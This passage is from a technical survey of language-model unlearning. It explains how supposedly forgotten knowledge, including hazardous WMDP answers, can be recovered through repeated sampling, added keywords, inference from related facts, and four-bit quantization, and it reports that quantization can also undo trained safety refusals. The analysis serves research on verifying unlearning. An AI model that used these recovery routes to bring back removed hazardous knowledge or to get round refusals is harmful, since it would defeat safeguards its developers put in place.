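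In one variant, Ye and colleagues replaced the vector toward Trump with one optimized to make the model refuse. This version worked best on plain questions, and its effectiveness varied more across question forms than the Trump version's did. Both versions detect the name in the same way, so the difference probably comes from the refusal itself.

### Forced-choice tests

A multiple-choice prompt can prevent a refusal from forming. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested this in chat models using WMDP's hazardous questions. When Llama-3.1-8B refused an open-ended question, the probability of the refusal's first token grew gradually from about layer 11. On multiple-choice questions, the model settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal token's probability stayed near zero. Disabling ten attention heads that promote the letters raised that probability from under 1% to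 about 5%, so competition from the letters explains some of the effect. Results for Qwen3-8B were weaker. Neither model had undergone unlearning, and the refusals concerned safety, so a refusal that means "I don't know" may behave differently.

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to check whether refusals were hiding knowledge. The models take images as well as text, and the forget set consists of invented people with photographs and biographies. The paper's method, FASD, combines likelihood suppression with redirection. It lowers the probability of the words that reveal the answer, and trains the model to imitate refusals from a copy of itself prompted to treat the person as unknown.

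Qwen3-VL-4B originally answered 49.2% of 120 forget-set questions correctly. Five existing methods left it between 41.7% and 49.2%, while FASD cut it to 1.67%, or two questions. Random guessing among four options would get about 30 right, and the chance of it getting two or fewer is less than one in a trillion, so the model was not guessing. It may have refused, since this was an ordinary multiple-choice test in which a refusal counted as a wrong answer, or it may have recognized the right answer and avoided it. Avoidance does not count as forgetting under Chen and colleagues' own criterion. The right answer should not consistently rank first, but it should not rank last either, because anyone could then recover it by picking the least likely option.

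Only the larger Qwen3-VL-8B was given a true forced-choice test, with no way to refuse. The test included two controls with unchanged weights. In one, the prompt told the model to say "I don't know". In the other, a refusal direction added at the last layer steered the model toward refusal.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Refusals, ordinary test | Correct, ordinary test | Correct, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
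| Original | 0% | 61.7% | 64.2% |
| Told to say "I don't know" | 100% | 0% | 43.3% |
| Steered to refuse | 92.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| FASD | 70.0% | 5.0% | 15.8% |

The controls had forgotten nothing, yet they scored zero on the ordinary test. They showed much of their knowledge on the forced-choice test but still scored about 20 points below the original model. Refusal alone can therefore lower a forced-choice score, and an unlearned model that scores 45% may know as much as it did before. When Chen and colleagues left out the likelihood suppression and kept the refusal training, the model scored 50.0%, close to the controls. Refusal alone therefore doesn't explain FASD's score of 15.8%.

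That score is also below the 25% expected from guessing, and guessing would score that low only about 1% of the time. But the ranks don't suggest that the model was systematically avoiding the right answer, which it ranked first for 19 questions, second for 36, third for 36 and last for 29. Always picking the last-ranked option would give 24%. When the researchers moved each option through all four positions, average accuracy rose to 27.7%, so the order of the options explains much of the shortfall. The larger model therefore comes close to meeting the criterion. Nobody has shown this for the smaller model, whose figure was 1.67%.

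The comparison has no retrained reference, and clues in a photograph might put a model without the knowledge above or below 25%. FASD also depends on the form of the input. On a separate set with reworded questions and altered photographs, the larger model got 40.0% right in the ordinary test, compared with 60.8% before unlearning. With rewording alone, it got only 3.9% right, so the altered photographs probably brought many of the answers back.

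### What many samples reveal

In the two-dimensional example, redirection lowered the probability of "Lisbon" for author X to 4.7%. A model that always picks the most probable token will never say it. Deployed models, however, often pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If each reply reveals the answer with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ replies does so is

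$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.047$, this is 4.7% for one reply, 54% for 16 and 96% for 64. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, named the measure in their title. More generally, they define it as the expected highest score among $k$ replies, so it can also use graded scores. To estimate it, they sampled $n = 200$ replies to each question. If $c$ of them reveal the answer, the estimate is

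$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, two revealing replies out of 200 give a leak@64 of

$$1 - \frac{136 \times 135}{200 \times 199} \approx 0.54$$

A high value doesn't prove that the model remembers. If unlearning had removed author X's birthplace and the model guessed evenly among 20 cities, it would say "Lisbon" 5% of the time and leak about as often as the redirected model. The results therefore need a retrained reference. Reisizadeh and colleagues included one in their tests of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU:

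| Model | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Given 128 tries, the retrained model produced the right answer to most questions by chance. NPO scored 0.745, which is 0.12 above the retrained model, and that gap is better evidence of remaining knowledge than the raw score. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, scored below the retrained model. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, finds replies that leak, adds them to the forget set and repeats the unlearning. The resulting model leaks almost nothing, but RULE also suppresses answers that a model without the knowledge would sometimes produce by chance.

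Leakage depends on the sampling settings. When the researchers sampled only from the few most probable tokens, drawing more replies hardly increased leakage on TOFU. They also observed that once a model produces the first token of a forgotten answer, it tends to produce the rest with high confidence. This could matter for redirected models, whose refusals depend heavily on the opening token, but none of the methods the researchers tested trains a model to refuse.

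A low leak@k can also come from a broken model. After NPO on WMDP, Zephyr-7B produced gibberish and leaked nothing. When given a fifth option for admitting ignorance, it chose that option more than 90% of the time. Gu and colleagues found a reason to distrust such choices when they replaced the text of an "I don't know" option with a remark about the weather in California. Some models unlearned by gradient-ascent methods still chose it often, but this preference fell toward chance when they shuffled the options.

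Later work has applied sampling to larger models. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to direct questions that unlearned models had stopped answering correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, sampling recovered 49% of the answers after NPO and 74% after RMU. There was no retrained reference model to show how many of these were guesses. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses leak@64 to evaluate unlearning that trains a model against probes.

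### Which words the answer depends on

If unlearning weakens the link between a prompt and a fact, some words in the prompt should lose their influence on the answer. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured this by deleting one token at a time. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the contribution of token $x_i$ is

$$C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) - LP(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y)$$

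where $LP$ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the ones on which the answer most depends.

On questions about news articles, Zhang and colleagues compared these important tokens before and after unlearning. The two sets were similar in 70% of cases where the model still answered correctly, but in only 35% of cases where it now answered wrongly. They conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on key words. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because they analysed whatever answer the model gave, and a wrong answer may depend on different words simply because it is a different answer.

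In a more telling recovery experiment, they added a sentence to each prompt repeating words that had mattered before unlearning, and always took the model's most probable reply. Averaged over six methods, this recovered 51% of forgotten answers about news, 31% about the Harry Potter books and 54% on WMDP, compared with 34%, 15% and 31% for sampling. The added sentence did not contain the answer, so many of the facts must still have been in the weights. The WMDP figure is less certain because the researchers tried several sets of words for each question, and some recoveries could be lucky guesses among four options. None of the six methods trains the model to refuse, but the same measurement on a redirected model could show whether a refusal depends on the person's name or on the form of the question.

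### Facts a model can work out

A model may also recover a forgotten fact by reasoning. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley from the Harry Potter books. A model that has forgotten they are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley, and can infer the relationship from that.

Even if unlearning had completely dismantled the knowledge circuit for the sibling fact, the model could still answer correctly by recalling each child's parents through other circuits and combining them. A retrained reference that had never read a sentence calling the two children siblings could do the same. A redirected model that gives the right answer may also have inferred it, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the circuit behind the refusal still works.

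Wang and colleagues want to block the inference as well. Their method searches the model for chains of facts that support the target. It then makes the model forget the target and a set of facts whose removal breaks every chain it found, chosen so that the model loses as little confident knowledge as possible. They score success by how far confidence falls in the weakest fact of each chain, where 1 means that every chain is broken.

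For Qwen3.5-27B with NPO, the score was 0.79 when the model unlearned only the targets, 0.93 when it also unlearned the selected supporting facts, and 0.97 when it also unlearned all of them. For Gemma 4 31B, the scores were 0.57, 0.70 and 1.00, but the model that scored 1.00 also scored zero on a reasoning benchmark and on nearby facts it should have kept. The score measures whether the supporting facts survive. It doesn't test the target's own circuit or whether the model draws the inference.

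Many of Qian and colleagues' questions use the forgotten fact as an unstated middle step. To name the continent where Louis Joseph held citizenship, a model would normally have to recall that he was a citizen of France. If it can't name the country but still answers "Europe", it may still be using the forgotten fact internally. In Llama-3.1-8B, NPO lowered accuracy by 72% on direct questions, by 61% on chains like this one, and by only 27% on questions that reason backward from a false consequence.

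These differences are suggestive, but a model could guess "Europe" from a French name, and answers to some kinds of question may be easier to guess than others. With independent facts, such as the invented birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiments, the model at least can't infer the answer from other facts it knows.

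## Why four-bit quantization can bring answers back

Developers often compress a finished model before they release it. Four-bit post-training quantization does this by rounding every weight to one of at most 16 levels. It shrinks the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 16 gigabytes, at the usual 16 bits each, to a little over 4. Rounding adds no facts, so if an answer reliably returns after quantization, it must have survived in the weights.

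### Rounding to a coarse grid

The simplest method divides the weights into blocks and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step $s$. The largest weight in the block and the number of bits $N$ determine the step:

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Take a block whose largest weight is 0.8. With four bits the step is 0.1, and with eight bits it is 0.00625. Suppose unlearning moves one weight in the block from 0.32 to 0.33:

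| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Eight bits | 0.31875 | 0.33125 |
| Four bits | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The eight-bit grid is fine enough to preserve the change unlearning made to the weight, but the four-bit grid rounds the old and new values to the same number. If this happened to nearly every weight, the compressed model would be almost identical to a compressed copy of the original and would still give the answers it was meant to forget.

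### From 21% to 83%

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) were the first to report this failure in detail, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. They used the MUSE benchmark to make 7-billion-parameter models forget either news articles or the Harry Potter novels, applying gradient ascent and NPO, each with or without a second loss to protect the retain set. That loss either trained the model on retain-set text or penalized it for departing from the original model's predictions on that text.

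The table shows verbatim recall of the novels. The model receives the start of a passage, and the score, out of 100, measures how closely its continuation matches the book.

| Model | Full precision | Eight bits | Four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain-set training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
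| NPO, retain-set training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

With unlearning methods that protected the retain set, models in full precision kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After four-bit quantization, they kept 83%. The second figure appears to be relative to the original model after the same quantization. For gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, Zhang and colleagues report 89%, which matches the quantized unlearned model's score of 75.6 divided by the quantized original's 85.3.

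Part of that 83% is not recovered knowledge. The four-bit retrained model had never seen the news articles, yet it scored 18.5 for verbatim recall on them, 54% of the four-bit original's 34.2. The novels are a better test because the retrained model reached only 16% of the original's score on them. Three of the four unlearned models reached 77% or more, and the fourth was barely above the retrained model.

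GPTQ and AWQ, two quantization methods that use sample text to reduce the damage from rounding, gave almost the same results on the news articles. Quantization recovered nothing after gradient ascent without protection, but that method had already ruined the model, which also scored zero on the retain set. On the novels, RMU had also reduced the retain-set score to zero. Quantization raised that score to 41.8 and verbatim recall from 14.2 to 50.5, so rounding reversed the damage as well as the forgetting.

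Zhang and colleagues attribute the return of answers to the small weight changes made during unlearning. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is typically about $10^{-5}$ in unlearning, whereas Llama-3-8B was pretrained at $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The loss that protects the retain set limits the weight changes further. Their remedy, SURE, raises the learning rate to $10^{-4}$ but trains only the modules with the largest gradients on the forget set. When SURE was applied to gradient ascent with the prediction penalty, verbatim recall of the novels was 16.6 before quantization and 16.4 after. However, the larger steps could harm the model's other abilities. In the version with retain-set training, its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

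### The argument from step size

Sadhu and colleagues give figures for this explanation, using models quantized to NF4, a four-bit format whose levels are closest together near zero, where most weights lie. Gradient ascent on all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights changed a typical weight by about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$. They put the NF4 step at about $8.4 \times 10^{-4}$, roughly 700 times as large.

They also argue that no choice of learning rate could close this gap. If unlearning may raise the retain-set loss by at most $\epsilon$, and it spreads its changes over $n$ weights with average sensitivity $\bar F$, the change to each weight can be no larger than about

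$$|\Delta\theta_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{n\,\bar F}}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\bar F \approx 1$ and all 8.03 billion weights, the limit is $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$. To move each weight by a full step, unlearning would have to confine itself to fewer than 0.001% of the weights. MANSU's circuit is far larger than that, at around 3%, so locating the circuit isn't enough. MANSU's last stage therefore imposes a minimum update size $\delta$:

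$$\Delta\theta_i \leftarrow \delta \cdot \text{sign}(\Delta\theta_i) \quad \text{whenever } 0 < |\Delta\theta_i| < \delta$$

MANSU trains for at most 30 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, so most weights can move by only about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ before the last stage enlarges the change at least 28-fold. An appendix instead describes this stage as resetting small updates to zero, but that would undo nearly all of the training, so enlargement is more plausible.

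The minimum also does not guarantee that a weight changes level. The narrowest gap between NF4 levels in these layers is about $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$, and Sadhu and colleagues multiply it by 0.704 to get their figure of $8.4 \times 10^{-4}$. About 35% of the circuit's weights lie further from zero, where the gaps are wider.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.763 before unlearning.

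| Method | Before quantization | After NF4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.260 | 0.310 | +0.050 |
| NPO | 0.443 | 0.423 | −0.020 |
| SimNPO | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.000 |
| LUNAR | 0.621 | 0.638 | +0.017 |
| MANSU | 0.430 | 0.390 | −0.040 |
| MANSU without the minimum update | 0.513 | 0.505 | −0.008 |

MANSU's accuracy fell after quantization in all eight combinations of two models and four question sets. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that NF4 amplifies the forgetting, because rounding carries a weight pushed past a boundary further, to the next level. But quantization also harms models in general. Their comparison doesn't include the original model quantized to NF4, so part of the fall may not be due to forgetting.

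Other rows of the table are hard to reconcile with the step-size argument. Sadhu and colleagues measured updates in every baseline that were between 47 and 828 times smaller than a step. If rounding erased such updates, all of these models should have returned to nearly the accuracy of a quantized original. Gradient ascent regained only a tenth of the accuracy it had lost, and NPO regained none. Training MANSU without the minimum update could also move most weights by only a small fraction of a step, yet its accuracy on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions rose by just 0.004 and 0.003 after quantization.

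Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Sadhu and colleagues write that accuracy recovered by 0.06 to 0.07 with every gradient-based method, which is more than the table shows. For gradient ascent on Qwen-3-8B, one table gives a rise of 0.017 on the cybersecurity questions and another gives 0.233.

### Larger changes through low-rank adaptation

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, accept the step-size argument but propose a different remedy. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

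$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Abitante and colleagues reason that this restriction protects the model's other abilities and so allows learning rates of $10^{-4}$ or more. They add the change to the original weights before quantization, so rounding applies to it too.

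The experiments used Llama-2-7B and the same news articles and novels as Zhang and colleagues. After four-bit quantization, LoRA raised the retain-set score for NPO on the novels from 50.2 to 58.1, and for gradient ascent on the news articles from 40.1 to 44.8. It also brought a measure of privacy leakage, for which 0 is ideal, closer to the retrained reference. For gradient ascent on the novels, that measure moved from −25.7 to −5.9.

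In LoRA, the product $BA$ generally alters every entry of the weight matrix. These results are therefore evidence for larger changes, or for some other effect of training with LoRA, and not for editing fewer weights.

### How small changes can survive

*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) points out a gap in the step-size argument. A change much smaller than a step vanishes only if the weight stays on the same side of a rounding boundary. There are always some weights close enough to a boundary for a small change to push them across it, and their quantized values move by a full step.

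If the earlier block with a step of 0.1 has ten weights spaced evenly from 0.305 to 0.395, the first five round to 0.3 and the other five to 0.4. If unlearning then raises each weight by 0.01, nine still round to the same level, but the one at 0.345 rises to 0.355 and now rounds to 0.4. The ten changes add up to 0.1 before rounding. After rounding, one weight has moved by 0.1, so the total change is the same.

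More generally, a weight at a random position between two boundaries crosses one with probability $|\Delta w|/s$ and then moves by $s$. Its expected movement is

$$\frac{|\Delta w|}{s} \times s = |\Delta w|$$

A layer's output adds up the contributions of thousands of weights, so the total can come through even when most individual changes don't. If all $n$ weights contribute equally, the total exceeds the random error from rounding by a factor of at least

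$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,|\Delta w|}{s}}$$

By Sadhu and colleagues' figures, about one weight in 700 crosses a boundary. Each output of an MLP's down-projection in Llama-3.1-8B sums over 14,336 weights, so about 20 of them cross, and the factor is 4.5. In the whole matrix of 59 million weights, about 85,000 cross, and the factor is about 290. The calculation assumes that a weight's position between boundaries is unrelated to how unlearning changes it, which Yuan and Yuan describe as a heuristic. This calculation would explain why NPO and the version of MANSU without a minimum update kept their effect after NF4 quantization.

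The averaging fails if all the changed weights lie in the middle of one interval. Suppose unlearning changes only weights between −0.035 and 0.035, raising each by 0.01. They round to zero both before and after because they stay below the boundary at 0.05, so quantization erases the whole change.

### Sixteen-bit training that freezes most weights

According to Yuan and Yuan, widely used unlearning code creates this situation by accident. It stores the weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps between values grow with the size of the weight. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, while a training step at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ changes a weight by only about 0.00001. The code rounds the result to the nearest BF16 value, which is the old weight, so the weight never changes, however long training lasts. Only weights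 smaller than about 0.004 have neighbouring values close enough for a step to reach.

Yuan and Yuan found that five of the seven public code repositories they examined store weights this way by default on a single graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues used one of the five. In two widely used training programs, unlearning left 83 to 95% of the weights unchanged. Sadhu and colleagues' baselines also ran on a single processor in one of these programs, open-unlearning, so freezing may have affected their results too.

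Yuan and Yuan tested whether freezing causes the recovery by repeating NPO on the news articles with different methods of rounding updated weights. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two nearest BF16 values at random, with the closer one more likely. If those values are 0.00012 apart, an update of 0.00001 moves the weight about one time in twelve, so small updates add up on average. The table gives verbatim recall, averaged over three random seeds. FP4 is another four-bit format.

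| Model | Weights changed | Before quantization | FP4 | GPTQ | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 57.0 | 46.8 | 43.1 | 50.3 |
| Retrained | – | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 20.8 |
| NPO, nearest rounding | 17% | 0.0 | 30.2 | 19.0 | 1.4 |
| NPO, stochastic rounding | 92% | 0.0 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| NPO, 32-bit weights | 100% | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Changing only the rounding reduced recall after FP4 quantization from 30.2 to 0.09. Keeping the weights in 32 bits, where the gaps between representable values are far smaller, worked about as well.

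However, all three unlearned models scored zero before quantization, while the retrained reference scored 20. Unlearning had gone too far, and that alone might have made recovery harder. Yuan and Yuan therefore compared earlier checkpoints, where recall was between 9 and 13. FP4 raised recall by 24.9 points with nearest rounding but by only 2.1 with either alternative. A second set of runs gave similar results. Even at these checkpoints, stochastic rounding had produced changes 79% larger than those from nearest rounding, so the size of the changes probably explains some of the difference.

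In another experiment, Yuan and Yuan avoided 16-bit arithmetic by training a 1-billion-parameter model in 32 bits to forget TOFU authors. They let training change only 9% of the weights. FP4 raised the average probability of the forgotten answers by 26.2 percentage points when these were the weights closest to zero, but lowered it slightly when they were random weights or the largest ones. Changing only near-zero weights was therefore enough to make the forgetting fragile in this model. In a single run on the 7-billion-parameter model, training only near-zero weights reproduced the recovery under GPTQ but only about a quarter of the recovery under FP4.

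### Why the four-bit format matters

Recall barely returned under NF4, even with frozen weights. FP4 and NF4 have different gaps around zero. FP4 rounds a weight to zero or almost zero if its magnitude is below about 8.6% of the largest in its block, whereas NF4 rounds to zero only below about 4%. In a block whose largest weight is 0.06, the limits are 0.0052 for FP4 and 0.0024 for NF4. At the usual learning rate, weights up to 0.0039 can move. FP4 rounds all of these to zero or almost zero, but some can cross NF4's limit.

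The same reasoning predicts the effect of changing the learning rate, which Yuan and Yuan tested with one run at half the usual rate and one at double. Halving the rate confines movement to weights below about 0.002, inside NF4's gap, and recall after NF4 rose to 38.4. Doubling it lets weights up to about 0.008 move, beyond FP4's gap, and recall after FP4 fell to 0.9. At the usual rate, NF4 still raised recall by 5.3 points at the earlier checkpoints. Sadhu and colleagues tested only NF4, which may be one reason they saw so little recovery.

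GPTQ's effect depended on the group size, which is the number of weights that share a step size. Verbatim recall returned when each row of the matrix had one step size, but hardly returned when each group of 128 weights had its own. Zhang and colleagues found recovery under GPTQ but didn't report their group size.

Yuan and Yuan acknowledge several limits to their work. With three seeds, their exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.25, however consistent the results. Their formal proof that rounding erases the updates covers at most a quarter of the weight blocks in a simple four-bit format and 2.5% in NF4. Stochastic rounding can also harm performance on the retain set unless the developer adjusts the learning rate or stops training earlier.

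In the main experiment, quantization brought back verbatim text. On questions about the same news articles, the frozen model scored 49.4 before FP4 and 48.4 after it, so it had never lost many of those answers. Freezing sometimes prevented forgetting. When Yuan and Yuan trained four layers of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, about 90% of the weights stayed frozen and the forget-set score fell only from 59.9 to 58.4, so quantization had almost nothing to restore.

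Freezing explains the existing evidence better than step size alone, but the success of the two remedies doesn't show which explanation is right, because both remedies would work under either one. SURE's higher learning rate lets larger weights move in BF16. LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero, where BF16 values are densest, so its early updates are less likely to be rounded away.

### What happens to a refusal

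Most of this evidence concerns likelihood suppression. The most direct test of redirection is in an appendix by Zhang and colleagues, who trained a model to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about famous people, then quantized it to four bits. The table gives the model's scores before and after quantization; lower scores mean more forgetting.

| Method | Fill in the blank | Questions | Adversarial prompts |
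|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 46.1 → 64.6 | 27.6 → 49.3 | 51.2 → 68.6 |
| NPO | 46.2 → 48.9 | 36.1 → 42.7 | 31.8 → 44.0 |
| Refusal training | 76.6 → 66.6 | 25.7 → 47.3 | 34.2 → 66.9 |

On ordinary questions, quantization reversed 43% of the drop that refusal training had produced, about the same as for gradient ascent and well above NPO's 16%. On adversarial prompts, it reversed 75% of the drop. Refusal training had little effect on fill-in-the-blank prompts, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower score after quantization to general damage.

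Four-bit quantization can undo a trained refusal, but the cause may be how the code stored the weights. Yuan and Yuan trained a Qwen2.5 model to give stock refusals to harmful requests and report that frozen weights made this training fragile under FP4 as well. Their experiment tested safety training rather than unlearning, but it suggests that the problem is not specific to losses that suppress an answer.

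LUNAR seems to hold up better. Shen and colleagues expected this because LUNAR makes large changes to a few weights. After four-bit quantization, the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the replies stayed at 0.060 in Gemma-7B and fell from 0.012 to zero in Qwen2-7B. In Llama2-7B it rose from 0.007 to 0.167. A retrained Llama2-7B scored 0.341 by guessing, so this rise may mean only that the model began to guess instead of refusing.

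In Sadhu and colleagues' tests, NF4 raised LUNAR's accuracy by 0.009 to 0.017. If the test set had the 100 questions they describe, each rise represents one or two more correct answers, although accuracy rose in all eight cases. LUNAR had also lowered accuracy on WMDP only slightly, so there was little to recover. Quantization restored 9% to 36% of that loss. These results don't support Sadhu and colleagues' warning that a redirected model is especially fragile under quantization, but they are a weak test of it.

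Rounding can also remove part of the shift without changing the model's accuracy. In the two-dimensional example, "I don't know" has a logit of $6g$, where $g$ is the strength of the shift, and "Lisbon" has a logit of 3. If rounding removed 40% of the shift, the refusal's logit would fall from 6 to 3.6, and the model would still refuse. If it removed 60%, the refusal's logit would fall to 2.4, and the model would answer "Lisbon".

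Whether an edit survives quantization therefore depends on how securely it is stored in the weights, regardless of whether it dismantles the knowledge circuit or redirects its output. A redirection made of large weight changes can survive while the circuit still works behind it. If an edit dismantled the circuit through small changes to near-zero weights, rounding could erase those changes and restore both the circuit and the answer.

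## Detection by comparing circuits before and after unlearning

Recovery tests can miss knowledge that is still in the weights, so Sadhu and colleagues examine the circuit itself. They score the connections that helped produce an answer before unlearning, score them again afterwards, and measure the relative change, which they call Circuit Attribution Divergence (CAD). They interpret a value near 0 as an intact circuit and a value near 1 as a circuit that unlearning has dismantled.

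### How a connection gets its score

Activation patching tests a connection directly. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt, such as "Where was author X born?", and on a corrupted prompt that names author Y instead. They then run the clean prompt again, but replace the signal that one component sends to another with the signal from the corrupted run. If this lowers the probability of "Lisbon", X's birthplace, relative to "Oslo", Y's birthplace, the answer depended on that connection.

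Each connection needs its own run, and even the small model GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe a faster estimate called edge attribution patching, which scores every connection at once. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. Let $L$ be a loss that rises as the model's preference for the right answer falls. The score of the connection from $u$ to $v$ is

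$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

The gradient $\nabla_v L$ measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the input to $v$. The score is therefore the difference between the two signals multiplied by this sensitivity.

This estimate fails where the loss is flat. Suppose a connection's value $s$ is 1 for author X and −1 for author Y, and the probability of "Lisbon" is $1/(1+e^{-6s})$. Changing $s$ from 1 to −1 lowers that probability by 0.995. But the gradient at $s = 1$ is only about 0.015, because the model is so confident there. Multiplying the gradient by the difference of 2 in $s$ gives a score of 0.03, even though the connection determines the answer. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same weakness.

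Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG, borrows a technique called integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, in $m$ steps, and averages the gradient over the blends:

$$s_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

If $s$ changes evenly with the blend, five steps give the gradient at $s$ = −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The score rises to 0.98, close to the true effect. Sadhu and colleagues also use five steps.

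Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the behaviour of GPT-2 small on six simple tasks at least as well as the plain method's circuits did. The plain method's scores can differ greatly from the exact effects of patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation between the two, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit.

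### From scores to CAD

If $s_e$ is the score of connection $e$ before unlearning and $s'_e$ its score afterwards, then

$$\text{CAD} = \frac{\sum_e |s_e - s'_e|}{\sum_e |s_e|}$$

The sums run over the connections of the original circuit. The table applies this to three connections, with invented scores for three unlearned models.

| Connection | Before | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
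| 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| CAD | | 0.03 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

For model B, the changes are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the original scores add up to 1, so CAD is 0.8. Model C has the highest CAD even though none of its connections became weaker. Sadhu and colleagues interpret values above 1 as connections whose effect has changed sign, but they also report averaging the absolute values of the scores over 50 questions, which discards the sign. With no negative scores, CAD can exceed 1 only if at least one connection's score has more than doubled, so it cannot exceed 1 for a circuit whose connections only weakened.

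CAD also measures only the original connections. If the model now retrieves the same fact through other connections, the original ones lose influence and CAD rises, even though the model can still give the answer.

A companion measure, activation shift, compares the activations of the components directly. If $a_i$ is the activation of component $i$ before unlearning and $a'_i$ its activation afterwards, the shift over a set of components $S$ is

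$$\text{AS}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{\|a'_i - a_i\|_2}{\|a_i\|_2}$$

Sadhu and colleagues calculate the shift separately for components inside and outside the circuit. A large shift inside and a small one outside would suggest a well-targeted edit, but wouldn't show whether the fact survived. In the earlier two-dimensional example, redirection moves author X's activation from (1, 0) to (1, 3). This is a shift of 3, but the first coordinate, which encodes Lisbon, is still 1.

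### Results on hazardous biology questions

The table gives Sadhu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP's biology questions. The last two rows are controls in which they applied MANSU, their method for dismantling a circuit, to other components.

| Model | Forget-set accuracy | MMLU | CAD | Shift inside circuit | Shift outside circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
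| Gradient ascent | 0.260 | 0.235 | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.311 |
| NPO | 0.443 | 0.563 | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.509 |
| SimNPO | 0.250 | 0.295 | 1.433 | 1.433 | 0.870 |
| LUNAR | 0.621 | 0.571 | 0.041 | 1.187 | 0.312 |
| MANSU | 0.430 | 0.573 | 1.143 | 0.412 | 0.138 |
| Random circuit | 0.500 | 0.470 | 0.743 | – | 0.394 |
| Lowest-ranked components | 0.551 | 0.451 | 0.511 | – | 0.481 |

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that MANSU dismantled the circuit and that LUNAR, which redirects to a refusal, left it intact. The contrast between the two is large. They also write that MANSU has the highest CAD, but the badly damaged SimNPO model has a higher one. They accept that a high CAD can reflect damage throughout the model, so they also require that the shift outside the circuit be small. It is uncertain how much damage SimNPO did, because an appendix gives an MMLU score of 0.553 for the same model, method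 and question set.

MANSU's own result is hard to call a collapse. If the scores are averages of absolute values, at least one connection's score must have more than doubled. The model also still answered 43% of the questions correctly. In another control, which applied the edits across the whole network, CAD was 0.672 although accuracy had fallen only to 0.697, so a large change in the scores can accompany a small change in the answers.

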